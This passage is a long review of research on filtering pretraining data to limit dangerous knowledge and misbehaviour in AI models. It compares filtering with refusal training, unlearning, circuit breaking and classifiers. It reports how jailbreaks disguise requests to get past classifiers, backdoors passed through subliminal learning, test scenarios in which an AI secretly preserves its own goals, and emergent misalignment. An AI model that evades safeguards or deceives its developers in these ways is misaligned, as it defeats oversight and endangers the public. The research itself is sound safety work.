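| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 points |
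| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The largest effects between different Pythia models often came after long fine-tuning that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text, so a developer might notice the damage.

Tang and colleagues found that part of the signal can lie in how often each number appears. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. The new sequences still passed on 40% to 92% of the animal preference in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. A reader checking such data for references to animals would find nothing to remove.

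None of this shows that a student model can learn an excluded body of facts from number sequences. The student has already learned what a cat is, and the numbers only make it more likely to choose one. Picking one animal out of 16 takes four bits of information, while a technical procedure would take thousands. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the usual tests can't distinguish a student that has acquired the teacher's preference for an animal from one that has acquired only the concept of it. The signal also seems imprecise, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that traits related to the teacher's can become more likely too.

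The channel can carry more than preferences, however. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites studies in which students learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, or acquired backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. Both are still far from detailed scientific knowledge, such as the contents of a virology chapter.

Facts could pass more easily when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for the next token. Tang and colleagues tested this kind of training on text that the student had written, screened for the name of the teacher's preferred animal. The preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Although the name was missing from the text, the teacher still gave it some probability as the next word, which the student could learn from. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most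 likely tokens, leaving 43 animal-name tokens out of the calculation greatly reduced the effect.

The same thing could happen with excluded knowledge. If a teacher has learned a dangerous fact and the text leads up to it, the teacher will give the right word a high probability, and the student can learn the fact even though no document contains it. Tang and colleagues did not test this with facts, but it follows from how the method works. A developer can prevent this by using a teacher trained with the same exclusion. Text written by a teacher is probably more likely to state an excluded fact outright than to carry a hidden signal, and the developer can at least run the subject filter over that text.

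### Working the facts out again

Some critics of filtering argue that a capable model won't need any of these routes. People invented every existing weapon from more general knowledge, without a document describing the finished result. A model trained on the general science could do the same if it reasons well. Developers could prevent this only by removing the science or weakening the reasoning, which would make the model much less useful. If the critics are right, filtering will protect less as models improve.

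The usual reply is that the original discoveries took years of experiments, many of which failed, because theory left several possibilities open. A model can suggest candidates, but someone still has to test them in a laboratory, and the novices whom filtering is meant to stop are the least able to do that.

The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of fact. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, use a distinction between systematic and arbitrary facts from earlier work on why language models state falsehoods. Systematic facts follow from rules, so a model that has learned to compare numbers can tell that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 without having seen that pair. Arbitrary facts, such as *The Shining* appearing in 1977, can't be worked out by reasoning, so the model has to read them somewhere. General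 knowledge can still narrow the range of possible answers. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) gives the example that anyone who knows what the World Health Organization is can tell it was not founded a million years ago.

Much of science lies between these extremes. Existing knowledge makes some unseen statements plausible without settling whether they are true. Suppose that, given everything in the training data, each plausible candidate has a probability of being true between α and β. Uzunoglu and colleagues show that the expected ratio of true to false statements among the candidates the model produces must then satisfy:

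- α / (1 − α) ≤ true / false ≤ β / (1 − β).

A filtered model has to infer an excluded fact as if nobody had discovered it, so it should produce falsehoods along with any facts it recovers. If each candidate statement has an even chance of being true, the model produces on average one false statement for each true one, and if the chance is one in ten, it produces nine.

How much a model's guesses at missing details help a user depends on whether the user can check each step. In a hypothetical ten-step recipe, each step lacks one detail, and the model has an even chance of guessing it correctly. If the user can test only the finished product, each attempt at the whole recipe has a 1 in 1,024 (2^10) chance of success. If the user can test each step before going on, and the model makes a fresh guess after each failure, the user needs about 20 tries at individual steps on average to complete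 the recipe.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also tested whether models can recover specific results they have never seen. They trained models to propose chemical formulas with stated properties, and DNA changes that would produce a stated pattern of gene activity. A proposal counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched an entry in a test set from after the model's knowledge cutoff. The models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once. This is because when many facts appear just once in a sample, many others are probably missing from it, and a model that reflects this gives more probability to statements it has not seen.

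This is fairly direct evidence for the critics, since the models recovered particular scientific results from related ones. But the models had trained on data for the same kind of task, and much of that data would be missing if a developer excluded the whole subject. Facts from one science helped with another only when combined with data from the second.

The critics' best examples come from mathematics. Uzunoglu and colleagues note that, while they were working on the paper, AI models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim about polynomials, and to a construction in which the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow break down in finite time. No training document could have contained either result. But a mathematician or a proof checker can verify such work without a laboratory. Software is similar, because someone attacking a program can see almost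 at once whether the attack works. This may be another reason removing security material lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score so little.

The evidence from biology so far gives this argument less support. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* kept their general biology knowledge but did not recover the excluded knowledge. Protein models trained without certain virus families did not make up for the gap by learning from other viruses. But the language models were small and answered without reasoning step by step, and protein models can't reason in words, so neither result is good evidence about a large model that can spend hours on a question.

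Models trained only on old text could provide a cleaner test, because everything after their cutoff is in effect excluded. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the developers of talkie, the model whose training text stops at 1930, repeat this question among their research aims. The developers also tried to teach talkie to program. In *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) interprets their results as showing that talkie can't really program, whereas a clever person from the 1930s could learn to. Talkie has only 13 billion parameters, so its results can't settle what the strongest models could do.

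Tests on historical events are less informative about whether a model can rederive excluded knowledge. Luo and colleagues found that historical models got worse at predicting descriptions of events from around their cutoff dates onwards. This is expected, because the name of a future president or the date of a battle is mostly arbitrary and so hard to derive from earlier text. Anyone who claims that such a model has rediscovered a scientific result also has to rule out a leak, since a modern footnote in the training data could have supplied the answer.

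*InquiTree* (2026) tested AI research agents on questions drawn from 30 scientific papers and found that they did worse on papers published after their training cutoff, so part of their success on earlier papers may have come from memory. But the models tested included DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, and the recent mathematical results show that newer models can do original work.

On this evidence, both sides are right about different subjects. Rederivation is already a serious problem for filters on hacking, because a model can easily test its guesses. It is a smaller problem in biology as long as testing each guess takes a skilled person and a laboratory, although a model that narrowed a hundred candidates to five would save that person most of the work. Filters would protect even less if simulations or automated laboratories made testing easier.

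### Why removing the related data is costly

A developer could try to prevent inference by also removing the facts that imply the excluded one. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, make this goal precise. Let K be the facts a model holds, R a set of rules for deducing one fact from others, and U the facts the developer removes. Write Ω(K \ U, R) for everything that follows from the remaining facts. Then:

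- The removal of a fact k is deep only if k is not in Ω(K \ U, R).

Suppose a developer removes the fact that Camila Flores has a child called Wyatt Ross. If the model retains the facts that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Camila's husband, rules about family relationships still imply that Wyatt is Camila's child. Removing either of those two facts would block this inference, but the same conclusion may still follow from other facts.

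Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others, then tried four unlearning methods on four language models. When the goal was to make a single relationship impossible to deduce, the methods either failed or also erased more than 20% of the unrelated facts.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, ran a similar test on newer models, using facts from the Harry Potter books. A model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it if it knows that they have the same parents. The researchers chose the 100 facts with the most supporting chains, and found about 28 chains per fact that Gemma 4 31B still held and about 32 for Qwen3.5 27B. They then compared removing only the target facts, removing every supporting fact their search had found, and removing a smaller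 set chosen to cut every chain with the least loss. One of their five unlearning methods gave these results:

| Model | Facts to remove | How far the supporting chains weakened (0 to 1) | Neighbouring facts with the same answer as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets only | 0.387 | 92.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.999 | 19.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and the smaller set | 0.583 | 84.4% |
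| Qwen3.5 27B | Targets only | 0.555 | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 61.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Targets and the smaller set | 0.883 | 89.1% |

The smaller set worked quite well on Qwen but left many chains usable on Gemma. Removing every supporting fact from Gemma also erased most of its information about nearby characters and events. Its score on MMLU, the general exam, fell only from 76.2% to 74.8%, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed nearly all the damage. The smaller set also became less effective as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the average score over all five methods fell from 0.99 with 50 target facts to 0.73 with 200, and an excluded subject would contain thousands of facts.

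Both studies removed facts from finished models, and some of the damage came from the unlearning methods, which are imprecise. Filtering would avoid that kind of damage because the model never learns the facts. But filtering is harder in another way, because to keep a model from learning one supporting fact, the developer has to remove or mask every passage that states or implies it, along with whatever else those passages teach.

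Removing related data would also take away more useful knowledge in science than in a family tree. Few other facts depend on who Ron's father is, but much of modern medicine depends on knowing how cells copy DNA and how antibodies recognise a virus. If a developer removed enough biology to block every inference about pathogens, the model would be of little use to a doctor.

Facts that little else implies, such as the measured effect of a particular mutation on how well a virus spreads, are easier to exclude. A model can't easily deduce such a result from other data, and removing it does very little harm to the model's knowledge of other subjects. Bloomfield and colleagues want to restrict this kind of data most tightly.

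## Filtering for behaviour rather than knowledge

Filtering can keep a model from learning a specialised fact that only a few papers contain. Rudeness can be learned from many kinds of text, so a model trained on novels, film reviews and political arguments learns enough to insult someone even if a filter has removed every abusive page.

Developers also filter data to change how models behave. Many use toxicity filters, which remove insulting, threatening or obscene text so that the model will write less of it. Researchers have also tried removing text about AI systems that deceive or harm people, in case models imitate them. Such filters can change behaviour, but in the experiments so far, adding suitable text has changed it more.

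### Recognising toxic text and producing it

The owner of an online forum might want a model that never writes abuse but can recognise it in other people's posts. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, found that toxicity filtering helps with the first and harms the second. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4, starting from a copy without its usual word list. Most of the filters used Perspective API, a classifier trained on comments from online forums, which scores text from 0 to 1. The researchers measured how often each model continued a prompt with toxic text, then fine-tuned it to recognise toxic text in four test sets. These are the average changes from a model trained on all the data:

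| Filter | Data kept | Producing toxic text | Recognising toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the least toxic documents | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| Remove scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Remove documents with a listed word | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% |
| Remove scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output and made recognition about 5% worse. Most of that loss came from two test sets designed to mislead classifiers. On the other two, accuracy fell by less than two points. Training on less text may also explain some of the loss, since this filter removed 39% of the data. The word list reduced toxic output about as much as the classifier at a threshold of 0.7, but discarded 50% more text.

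Longpre and colleagues also tested a quality filter that keeps text resembling Wikipedia and books, and it made the models produce more toxic text. This may be because books had the highest toxicity scores of any source in the Pile, another corpus they examined.

Longpre and colleagues advised developers to prioritise a model's ability to recognise toxic text during pretraining, because later training can suppress toxic output. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further and added toxic text to the training data. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on roughly 20 billion tokens of C4, plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They varied the posts' share of the data from 0% to 25% and kept the amount of C4 constant.

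They then tried several ways of making the finished models less toxic. Steering finds directions in a model's internal activity that separate toxic text from harmless text, and pushes the activity away from the toxic side as the model writes. Preference training teaches the model to favour the better of two answers. Perspective API rated the results from 0 to 100 on prompts from two datasets, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts (RTP):

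| Treatment | Toxigen, no 4chan | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RTP, no 4chan | RTP, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Adding 4chan posts to the training data made the untreated model more toxic, but after each treatment it was less toxic than the model trained without those posts. The benefit under steering shrank when 4chan text made up more than 10% of the data.

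Strong steering makes the 4chan model's advantage look larger than it is, because it damaged that model's general predictions more (a loss of 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the other model). Medium steering of the 4chan model did about as much damage as strong steering of the other model. In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RTP (14.3 against 13.3). The result for weak steering is more convincing, because weak steering hardly damaged either model.

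Li and colleagues explain the benefit by how models store concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than its internal activity has dimensions, so their directions overlap. If *v*ᵢ is the direction for concept *i*, with length 1, the researchers define its entanglement as:

- Eᵢ = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*.

A concept's entanglement is 0 if the direction that represents it in the model is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. Pushing a model away from a highly entangled concept also disturbs unrelated ones. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, entanglement fell as the researchers added more examples of a rare concept. The evidence from the larger models is modest. When a quarter of the training data came from 4chan, simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity recognised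 toxic text only about one percentage point more accurately, on average.

The experiment is better evidence against trying to remove all abusive text than for seeking out 4chan posts to add. Its comparison model trained on C4, a dataset already filtered with a word list, whereas an ordinary web corpus contains plenty of abuse.

### Removing bad examples and adding good ones

A developer can rewrite harmful text instead of deleting it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5, then had a language model rewrite those that scored 1 to 3 with an explanation of the harm. For example, the model turned a page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The researchers turned the worst pages, which scored 4 or 5, into dialogues where an assistant refuses a harmful request, and into short pieces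 on why such requests are wrong.

They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures, and gave all of them the same later training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. In their main comparison, the models then complied with almost no harmful requests. The differences appeared after the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. The share of harmful requests that succeeded was then:

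- 38.8% with the original data.
- 43.8% with only the pages that scored 0.
- 33.6% with the rewritten pages added to those.
- 25.1% with the refusals added as well.
- 20.0% with the moral lessons added too.

Marking harmful passages with a special tag during pretraining reduced the figure further, to about 8%. Average scores on general tests barely differed between the mixtures.

Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen harmful text can't learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, but with one model per mixture, a five-point rise is weak evidence that filtering made things worse. The fall to 20% is more convincing, but it is less surprising because the added dialogues show exactly the behaviour that scores well on the test.

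A similar question arises about text on AI. The web contains many novels, news stories and research papers in which AI systems lie to people or resist being switched off. A model that developers later train to act as an AI assistant might learn from these how an assistant is supposed to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using 6.9-billion-parameter models and nearly the same training recipe as *Deep Ignorance*.

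Their filter removed any document that contained a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "transformer", or that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". This removed 9.3% of pretraining documents and 7.9% of midtraining documents. The word "transformer" would also catch pages about electrical equipment, but the researchers accepted many false positives because they wanted to miss as little as possible. For other models, they kept all the data and added text in which AI systems behave well or badly in risky situations. Language models wrote this text, which made up about 1% of the total.

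The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad course of action. One asks an AI system that is designing its successor whether to give it the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own. The added text covered the same situations as 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect carried over. The models chose the bad action this often:

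| Training data | Covered questions | Held-back questions | Covered questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% |
| Bad examples added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% |
| Good examples added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% |
| Text about AI removed, good examples added | 4.2% | 4.0% | 15.6% |

On the covered questions, removing text about AI lowered the rate by 14 points, and adding good examples lowered it by 36. Post-training shrank the filter's effect to four points, but the good examples kept an advantage of nearly 22 points. After post-training, adding the filter to good examples made little difference, and whether it helped or hurt depended on the wording of the prompt.

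The effect of removal may be smaller than it looks. Choosing at random gives 50%, so the unfiltered model's 44.7% partly reflects the lack of a strong preference. The unfiltered model also had the strongest bias of all the models towards whichever answer came first, and because the researchers asked each question with the answers in both orders, that bias pulls its score towards 50%. On a separate personality test, the filtered model scored close to chance and showed more of the undesirable traits than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had learned little about how an AI system should behave.

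The good examples have limits too. The researchers generated about 2,800 documents for each covered question. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both the covered and the held-back questions in the same style, so the results don't show how well the effect extends to very different questions. Adding fiction about kind AI systems, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, helped much less. Good examples also lowered the average on seven general tests by two to four points after post-training, compared with about one point for filtering. However, a developer can add good examples to an existing model, whereas filtering the pretraining data requires training again from the start. Adding the examples only in the last 1% of training still gave a rate of 15.2% after post-training.

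When the researchers spread the bad examples throughout training, the model chose the bad action less often after post-training than the unfiltered model did. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that early exposure makes behaviour easier to correct. But when the bad examples came only in midtraining or later, the model chose the bad action about 45% of the time after post-training, well above the unfiltered model's rate. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this, and they could not afford to repeat the training runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

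### Precise facts and general tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis that would reconcile these results with their own success in biology. They suggest that filtering can durably remove precise knowledge, such as scientific facts, that comes from a small share of documents. They doubt that it can do the same for what they call propensities, which a model can display without precise knowledge. Examples include being toxic, attempting to comply with harmful requests and following a particular set of principles.

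To test this, they took two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and tried to make them comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning on 3,900 examples of compliance worked nearly as well on the filtered model as on the unfiltered one. Prompts containing several such examples worked considerably better on the filtered model. These results support the hypothesis, but the models were small. They also came from one of the studies that prompted the hypothesis, so the results are not independent confirmation.

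In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, the model trained with medical words removed learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one. Refusing is a tendency, so this result seems to conflict with the work on toxicity, but Rathi and Radford argue that it doesn't. The filtered model can recognise a medical question by its unfamiliar words, whereas toxic text mostly uses words that also occur in harmless text. "Go back where you came from" contains no unfamiliar words, and a model has to see how people use it to learn that it is often an insult.

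So the hypothesis needs a qualification. A model can still learn to refuse questions about a subject it doesn't know, provided the subject is easy to recognise. The filtering method also matters, since document filtering made the same refusals harder to learn.

Many harmful requests involve both a model's knowledge and its tendencies. Trying to answer a request for help with a pathogen is a tendency, but answering it correctly takes knowledge. A model whose training data was filtered to remove biology might try to help and get the details wrong. That may be enough to prevent misuse, even though the filter has not made the model more cautious.

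The same distinction suggests that filtering some text about AI could still be useful. Tice and colleagues point out that detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model work out when developers are watching. These details are precise knowledge found in relatively few documents, so if O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis is right, a filter should work better against them than against stories about rebellious robots. The experiment with the AI filter did not test this separately.

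### Harmless-looking data

To filter for behaviour, a developer also has to predict which documents will cause it. Scoring text for harm is error-prone even when the harm is supposed to be visible. One language model that Maini and colleagues tried as a classifier gave a joking article about motorised sunglasses a harm score of 4, citing self-harm and radiation.

Other data are harmful in ways that a toxicity score would miss. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on polite but subtly bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. All four then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Neither removing text about AI nor adding good examples gave consistent protection. After training on risky financial advice, the model with good examples recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. A toxicity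 filter would probably have kept most of that financial advice. Similarly, a reader would find nothing to remove from the number sequences that pass on a preference in subliminal learning.

Data could pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. A document's effect may also depend on the rest of the dataset. A filter that scores documents one at a time can't detect this, so a developer has to train a model on the data and test how it behaves.

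## Data filtering compared with controls added after pretraining

When a developer finds in testing that a finished model knows something dangerous or behaves badly, it rarely starts again with different data, because pretraining takes too much time and money. Instead, it can train the model to refuse certain requests, try to erase or scramble the model's knowledge of a subject, or run a second program that screens prompts and answers. Each of these partly substitutes for data filtering. How well they compare with filtering depends mostly on whether the developer keeps the model's weights on its own servers or releases them.

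### How the later controls work

In refusal training, the developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal, and adjusts the model's weights to make the refusal more probable. This takes little computation and can cover almost any subject. But the model still has the harmful knowledge, and a jailbreak, meaning a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards, may bring it out. Anthropic acknowledges that jailbreaks may work against its own models and against the classifiers it uses to screen them.

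Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse on text about the unwanted subject, so that the model gets worse at predicting that text. Other methods change the model's internal activity, the list of numbers it computes at each layer as it reads. RMU, which several filtering studies used for comparison, pushes this activity in a random direction on text about the unwanted subject and keeps it the same on other text.

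Circuit breaking is similar, but it defines the change by the model's original activity. Let *h* be the activity a text produced before the training and *h*′ the activity it produces afterwards. The training has two aims:

- On text about the dangerous subject, turn *h*′ until it is at right angles to *h*, so that *h* · *h*′ = 0.
- On other text, keep *h*′ as close to *h* as possible.

If the first aim succeeds, later layers no longer receive the signals they used to process the subject. O'Brien and colleagues did this with small sets of added weights at six layers of their models. They also tried a version with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activity during training in ways likely to produce the unwanted answers. This trains the model not to give those answers even when its activity is disturbed. The two versions performed about equally well overall.

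Classifiers check the conversation without changing the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes two generations, both trained on examples generated from written rules about what the model may help with. The first generation checked prompts and answers separately. It cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and made it refuse another 0.38% of harmless questions. Attackers could still succeed by disguising what a request or an answer was about. For instance, an answer about "food flavorings" looks harmless when read without the prompt that gave the phrase another meaning.

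Anthropic therefore built a classifier that reads the prompt and answer together. This more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks but took 50% more computation. To reduce that computation, the company added a linear probe that screens each exchange first. The probe multiplies each number in the model's internal activity by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the exchange if the total is high. The model has already computed those numbers to answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. Only flagged exchanges go on to the classifier.

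The full system adds about 1% to the computation. In a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless questions. Testers made 198,000 attempts to defeat it over more than 1,700 hours. They found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak, which is a single attack that works on many different questions. This result can't be compared directly with the earlier 4.4%, which is the success rate of known attacks, because these testers were looking for new ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the system, says that no defence is perfectly robust and that attackers usually find ways around defences that used to work.

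Jailbreaks can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Some of the disguises used in jailbreaks lowered the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%. Others lowered it much less, so Anthropic expects attackers to find disguises that preserve more of the model's ability.

Because dangerous requests are rare, most of the requests a classifier blocks may be harmless, just as most of the documents a data filter removes may be. Suppose 10 requests in a million are dangerous. A classifier that catches all 10 and wrongly refuses 0.05% of the rest blocks about 500 harmless requests, so only about 2% of its refusals are correct. These mistakes do less harm than a data filter's, because a wrong refusal deprives one person of one answer, and they can rephrase the question, while a wrongly removed document is missing for every user of the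 model.

The main differences between the controls are:

| Control | What it changes | What it costs | How to revise it | Who can remove it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | What the model learns | Under 1% of training computation in *Deep Ignorance*, and some knowledge of neighbouring subjects | Train further to restore a subject; pretrain again to exclude more | Anyone with the weights and enough suitable text | When a prompt or search tool supplies the missing material |
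| Refusal training | How the model responds to a request | Little computation; some refusals of harmless requests | More post-training | Anyone with the weights, sometimes by accident | Against jailbreaks |
| Unlearning | How well the finished model can use its knowledge of a subject | Little computation; often some damage to neighbouring subjects | More training of the finished model | Anyone with the weights and a little suitable text | After brief fine-tuning |
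| Circuit breaking | How the model processes a subject | Little computation; small losses on general tests | More training of the finished model | Anyone with the weights, sometimes by accident | After fine-tuning, even on unrelated text |
| Classifiers | Which prompts and answers get through | About 1% more computation for every answer in Anthropic's latest system; some wrong refusals | Retrain and replace the classifier | Whoever runs the model | Against disguised requests, and wherever the classifier isn't running |

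The computing overheads in the table are percentages of different totals. A developer filters the data once, before pretraining, but runs a classifier every time someone uses the model. For a popular model, 1% of the computation used to run it could easily be more than 1% of the computation used to pretrain it.

### Company-hosted models

A company that hosts its own model can correct a safeguard within weeks of finding it too weak or too strict. After Amazon reported a way past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

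The company later moved the boundary the other way for biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote its rules with advice from experts, to set out harmless uses in more detail, and then retrained the classifier. The new classifier interrupts many fewer harmless biology questions than the launch version. A developer that had drawn the same boundary with a data filter, and later decided that the filter had removed too much, would have had to train the model on the missing texts.

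Hosting also lets a company see patterns that no single conversation reveals. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers on past conversations to look for jailbreaks that the immediate check missed. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company said in September 2026 it had disrupted several possible attempts by scientists to do research that could have helped develop biological weapons. Anthropic stopped the research even though it could not tell whether the work was legitimate. A developer that decides what to block during conversations, rather than what to exclude from training data, therefore still faces the dual-use problem, although it has more information because it can see what the person has asked for.

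Classifiers also work only while they are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors test and rate the company's models. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have blocked.

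Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own staff or from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Employees read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap caused real harm, but says that finding it makes it more likely that other gaps remain undiscovered. Nobody can switch off a data filter by mistake in this way. If Anthropic had kept the relevant biology out of the training data, the contractors' models would have known less about it, whatever the settings.

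### The objection from tools

Anthropic has experimented with filtering but prefers classifiers. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at the company, wrote on X in 2026 that it had considered filtering as a defence against chemical and biological weapons and decided that it was the wrong fit. Wei wrote that filtering was attractive because, if a model knew nothing about the subject, the company would not have to worry about jailbreaks or about someone stealing the weights.

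According to Wei, however, removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had a fairly small effect on the models' abilities. Removing more had mixed results, and making the models unhelpful for weapons work would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that they became much less useful to scientists. Wei expected the problem to get worse as models rely less on memory and more on their own research with tools. Anthropic had also tried to filter data relevant to that ability, but this did not give enough assurance against misuse. Wei thought classifiers were easier than filtering to adapt to new threats and jailbreaks. The conclusion covered only chemical and biological weapons, and Wei left open the possibility of filtering subjects with few beneficial uses, or papers on how developers keep AI systems under control.

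The first of these points agrees with Anthropic's published experiment, in which Chen and colleagues removed about a third of a model's advantage over guessing on a test of weapons-related knowledge. They presented this as encouraging, but the reduction may look small to someone deciding whether a model is safe to release. Wei's account is useful because it comes from someone with access to much stronger models than outside researchers can train. It is hard to check, however, because Wei gave no figures for the later work and some of the reasons, including the one about broad filtering, were predictions.

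A reader of Wei's statement drew a stronger conclusion from it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a filter works perfectly, so that the model's weights contain nothing about the dangerous subject and everything about all the others.
2. The model can still look the subject up, read what it finds and reason about it.
3. To prevent that, the developer has to train the model not to use its tools that way, or monitor it with something like a classifier.
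4. A control that can do this can also stop a model that knows the subject from talking about it.
5. So the developer needs the control anyway, and once it has the control, the filter is unnecessary.

The fourth step is the weakest. When a model researches a dangerous subject, a classifier can read its searches and documents along with its answer, but when the model answers from memory, the classifier has only the prompt and the answer, and the attacker may have disguised both. A control could therefore be good at catching misuse through tools and still miss some of the answers that come from memory.

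The argument also leaves out controls that work only some of the time. Suppose a classifier stops 99% of attempts to get dangerous help, and filtering leaves the model unable to answer half of those that get through. Filtering then reduces successes from 10 to 5 per 1,000 attempts. It would do less if the attackers who can defeat the classifier can also find the missing material, which is quite likely for experts and less likely for novices. Filtering can therefore still be useful for a hosted model, but the objection is right that its benefit is limited to what it adds to the other controls. A company has to weigh that smaller benefit against the full loss of usefulness to its users in science.

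### O'Brien's replies

Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work in *Deep Ignorance*, replied publicly to Wei, speaking for himself. He welcomed the report but wanted to know more before changing his mind. He asked whether Anthropic had filtered with a simple word list or in several stages, and how much legitimate knowledge the models had lost for each reduction in dangerous knowledge. He also asked whether the tests were exam questions or long tasks written by experts, and whether the company had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects. In his own project, replacing the removed texts with general biology had made up for most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

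O'Brien argued that a filter can be more precise than Wei's account suggested. The models in *Deep Ignorance* scored close to guessing on one version of the weapons-related test and did about as well on school and college biology as models trained on unfiltered data. But those models were small, and the test measured factual knowledge. Anthropic had to consider models that can carry out long research tasks, for which a good grasp of general biology may be enough. O'Brien and Wei could both be right about the models they worked with. O'Brien thought a study of filtering at many model sizes would answer many of the questions, and hoped Anthropic would publish one if it had the results.

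O'Brien and colleagues argued that classifiers greatly reduce the success of jailbreaks but are unlikely to stop all of them, so data filtering is useful as a further layer of defence. They added that filtering can help a company argue that its model is incapable of some harm, and not only prevented from attempting it. If the model still can't do the harmful task after determined efforts to retrain it, that is good evidence that it lacks the capability. Refusals and classifiers can support only the claim that the model is prevented from attempting the task.

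O'Brien's third reply was that a company need not choose between a safe model and a useful one. It could pretrain and midtrain one model on filtered data, then make two versions:

- The general version goes through ordinary post-training and serves the public. O'Brien thought this would suit more than 99% of users.
- The specialist version first trains on the material that the filter removed, along with any other sensitive data, and then goes through post-training. Only registered users, such as biologists, have access to it.

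Anthropic already gives some users access to models whose answers its classifiers don't restrict. The public uses a model trained on the dangerous material, with a classifier restricting its answers, and a jailbreak can get past the classifier. Under O'Brien's proposal, a jailbreak of the public version would reach only a model that was never trained on that material. But the developer would have to train, test and secure a second model, and the public version would be worse for people who have a good reason to ask about virology but haven't registered, as would often be true of students and doctors.

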